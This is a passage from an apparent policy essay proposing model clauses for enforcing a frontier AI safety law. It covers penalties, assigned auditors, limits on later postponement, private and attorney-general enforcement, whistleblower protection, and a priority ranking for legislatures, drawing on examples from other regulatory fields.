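> (6) A developer that files late shall pay 0.01 per cent of its yearly revenue for each day of delay, up to 1 per cent. A court may fine a developer up to 5 per cent of its yearly revenue for filing a false report or obstructing an inspection.

Under this clause, a late report would cost a company with revenue of $500 million $50,000 a day, and one with $50 billion $5 million a day. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whatever the company's size. The state can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement, or $365,000 over a full year, which the smallest company covered by that rule earns in about six and a half hours.

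The evidence that penalties work is fairly strong when a breach is easy to see, as with the board quotas in Norway and France, but weak when nobody applies them, as with the European borrowing limits. Clause (6) therefore makes the daily charge automatic and leaves only the more serious accusations to a court. It costs little public money, but developers would oppose it and some would sue. Heavy fines can also give a company a reason to hide its mistakes, so the clause punishes false reports and does not fine a developer for an incident it reports honestly and on time.

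### Auditors that developers don't choose

> (7) The Office shall assign an auditor to each developer and pay the auditor from the levy. The fee shall not depend on what the auditor finds. A developer may object only if the auditor has a conflict of interest or lacks the necessary skills.

The Gujarat audit trial was a good experiment and directly supports this clause, but it took place in one industry in one Indian state. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that auditors who compete for a company's business may approve whatever it does, and notes that evidence on the alternatives is limited. Kalkar and colleagues add the example of credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get the top rating for its securities from one agency could try another.

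Kalkar and colleagues would go further than clause (7) and separate the body that approves auditors from the one that assigns and pays them. Auditors would be paid for completing stages of work, with no bonus for finding more failures. The researchers admit that many of the institutions in their plan don't exist yet. Some of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI, which could gain business from mandatory audits.

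California's SB 813 creates a state system for approving independent verifiers by 2028 but doesn't require any developer to use one, so it is only a partial first step. A cheaper model is the FCA's "skilled person" review, in which the regulator can order an independent examination of a particular firm at the firm's expense. This model would suit a legislature that can't pay for regular audits, as long as the regulator chooses the reviewer.

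### Changing the law later

> (8) A minister may postpone a date in this Act or exempt a developer only if at least 60 days have passed since the Office published its advice on the change. A developer must give the Office 30 days' notice before it drops a safety test it has publicly promised to run.

The second sentence closes a gap in California's SB 53, which lets a developer change its safety framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later.

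This step has the weakest support, because the evidence comes from a few countries whose experiences conflict. Britain's climate committee helped stop the government from loosening a carbon budget, but New Zealand's parliament cut its methane target against its commission's advice. Gaikwad and colleagues find that protections in statutes tend to last longer than those in executive policies, though they take longer to create. Even so, the European Union has amended its AI Act to postpone duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027.

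Clause (8) restrains ministers, and a later majority could still repeal it, along with the levy, by an ordinary vote, though it would have to do so in public. Some people object that binding future legislatures is undemocratic, and they would be right about a clause that required a two-thirds majority for repeal. Such a clause would also preserve the drafters' mistakes in a field where they are likely to make many. The only significant drawback of clause (8) is delay, and since the 60 days apply only to postponements and exemptions, a government could still tighten the rules at once.

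### Matching each promise to a provision

North Carolina's AI roadmap assigns an owner and a date to all 25 of its recommendations, but a member of the council behind it told Gaikwad and colleagues, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." For the state's own AI systems, the researchers found nothing in the provisions they examined that identifies which later law, spending decision or contract would give residents an enforceable right.

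One proposal is to map each recommendation to the provision that implements it. Drafters can do the same with a bill and add a column for the later decisions each provision still depends on.

| Promise | Provision | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The public can see which companies the law covers | Clause 1 | Publish the first list |
| Inspectors can examine unreleased models | Clause 3 | Write security rules for handling them |
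| The Office has a steady income | Clause 5 | Send out the first bills |
| Late reports cost money | Clause 6 | Define "yearly revenue" for groups of companies |
| Auditors don't depend on developers | Clause 7 | Approve enough qualified auditors |
| Someone can act if the Office fails | None | Add a clause |

Each task in the last column needs a named official and a date. The proposal is based on interviews with nine council members and 49 documents. Nobody has yet tested whether mapping improves enforcement, but it takes a drafter a few days, and here it reveals a serious omission.

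### When the enforcement body does nothing

Clauses (1) to (8) all depend on the Office. New York City's experience with hiring software shows that an agency can have the necessary powers and hardly use them.

Private lawsuits are the strongest alternative to public enforcement, but also the most likely to provoke a backlash. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation, and the next year the legislature limited each person to a single award. Private suits would also be difficult under an AI safety law, because a skipped test may not have harmed anyone who could sue. California and New York don't let private citizens sue for the penalties in their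 frontier AI laws.

A narrower right would let people sue the Office itself. Several American environmental laws allow such suits against the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to perform a mandatory duty.

> (9) Any person may ask a court to order the Office to carry out a duty for which this Act sets a date. The attorney general may also enforce the Act against a developer. An employee or contractor who reports a breach may sue an employer that retaliates.

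Courts can enforce a duty effectively when it is precise. The judges in the consumer bureau cases could order the bureau's leaders to request money because the statute described how the funding worked. The employees' union, whose members had jobs at stake, brought one of the cases. But Nepal's Supreme Court could not investigate war crimes itself, and no judge could run an AI inspection programme. Lawsuits would also take up some of the Office's time and let campaigners influence its priorities.

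If the attorney general can also sue, two officials would have to neglect the law before it went unenforced. The California case against OpenAI shows that an attorney general may be willing to act. But many American attorneys general are elected, and one who receives donations from the industry, or wants its jobs in the state, may be unwilling to sue.

Whistleblower protection costs the public very little and may uncover breaches that inspectors would miss. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed more of them than either auditors or the main financial regulator had. Clause (9) covers contractors because they may be the ones running the tests. Whistleblower protection can only partly replace inspection, since an engineer may not know that a colleague's report is false.

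### What to keep if money or votes are short

A legislature that can't pass all of this should probably add the steps in the following order.

| Order | Step | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say who must comply | It costs little, and every other step depends on it |
| 2 | Require a specific report by a fixed date | A missing report is the cheapest breach to detect |
| 3 | Give an office power to inspect | It has the best evidence, and a small team can start the work |
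| 4 | Fund the office through a levy | Inspections can continue after public attention fades |
| 5 | Scale the penalties | They work once somebody can detect a breach |
| 6 | Require incident reports and publish results | They help inspectors decide where to look |
| 7 | Assign and pay the auditors | The evidence is good but narrow, and the system takes years to build |
| 8 | Slow down later changes | The evidence is thin, and a majority can override the rule |

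This ranking involves judgement, because no study compares all eight steps. Inspection ranks above penalties mainly because, under the European borrowing rules, stronger enforcement bodies made a clear difference and prescribed sanctions did not. If a law relies on outside audits as its main check, step 7 should move up to third, since officials might trust reports that the developers had in effect bought. The protections in clause (9) cost little, so drafters can add them at any stage.

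Supporters of a modest bill often argue that a weak law may be strengthened later. This does happen, but it can take many years. Norway added a penalty to its board quota within about two years. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a commission on job discrimination that could investigate complaints and try to settle them, but it couldn't take employers to court until Congress gave it that power in 1972. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 began with similarly weak enforcement, which Congress didn't greatly improve until 1988. Spain took 17 years to make its board target binding, and Britain is still debating fines for missing modern slavery statements after 11 years.

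These examples overstate the chances that a weak law will later be strengthened, because laws that stayed weak attract less attention. Some laws, such as Colorado's AI act, became weaker. Workers could bring their own lawsuits under the civil rights law from the start, and one of these led to a landmark Supreme Court ruling in 1971, a year before the commission gained the power to sue. Norway's government could count the companies that had ignored the voluntary quota.

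A weak AI safety law is therefore more likely to prove worthwhile if it includes at least the first two steps, a list and a deadline, because its supporters could later show which developers had failed to report. Even then, a wait of eight or 20 years would be very long for a technology that has changed so much since 2022.
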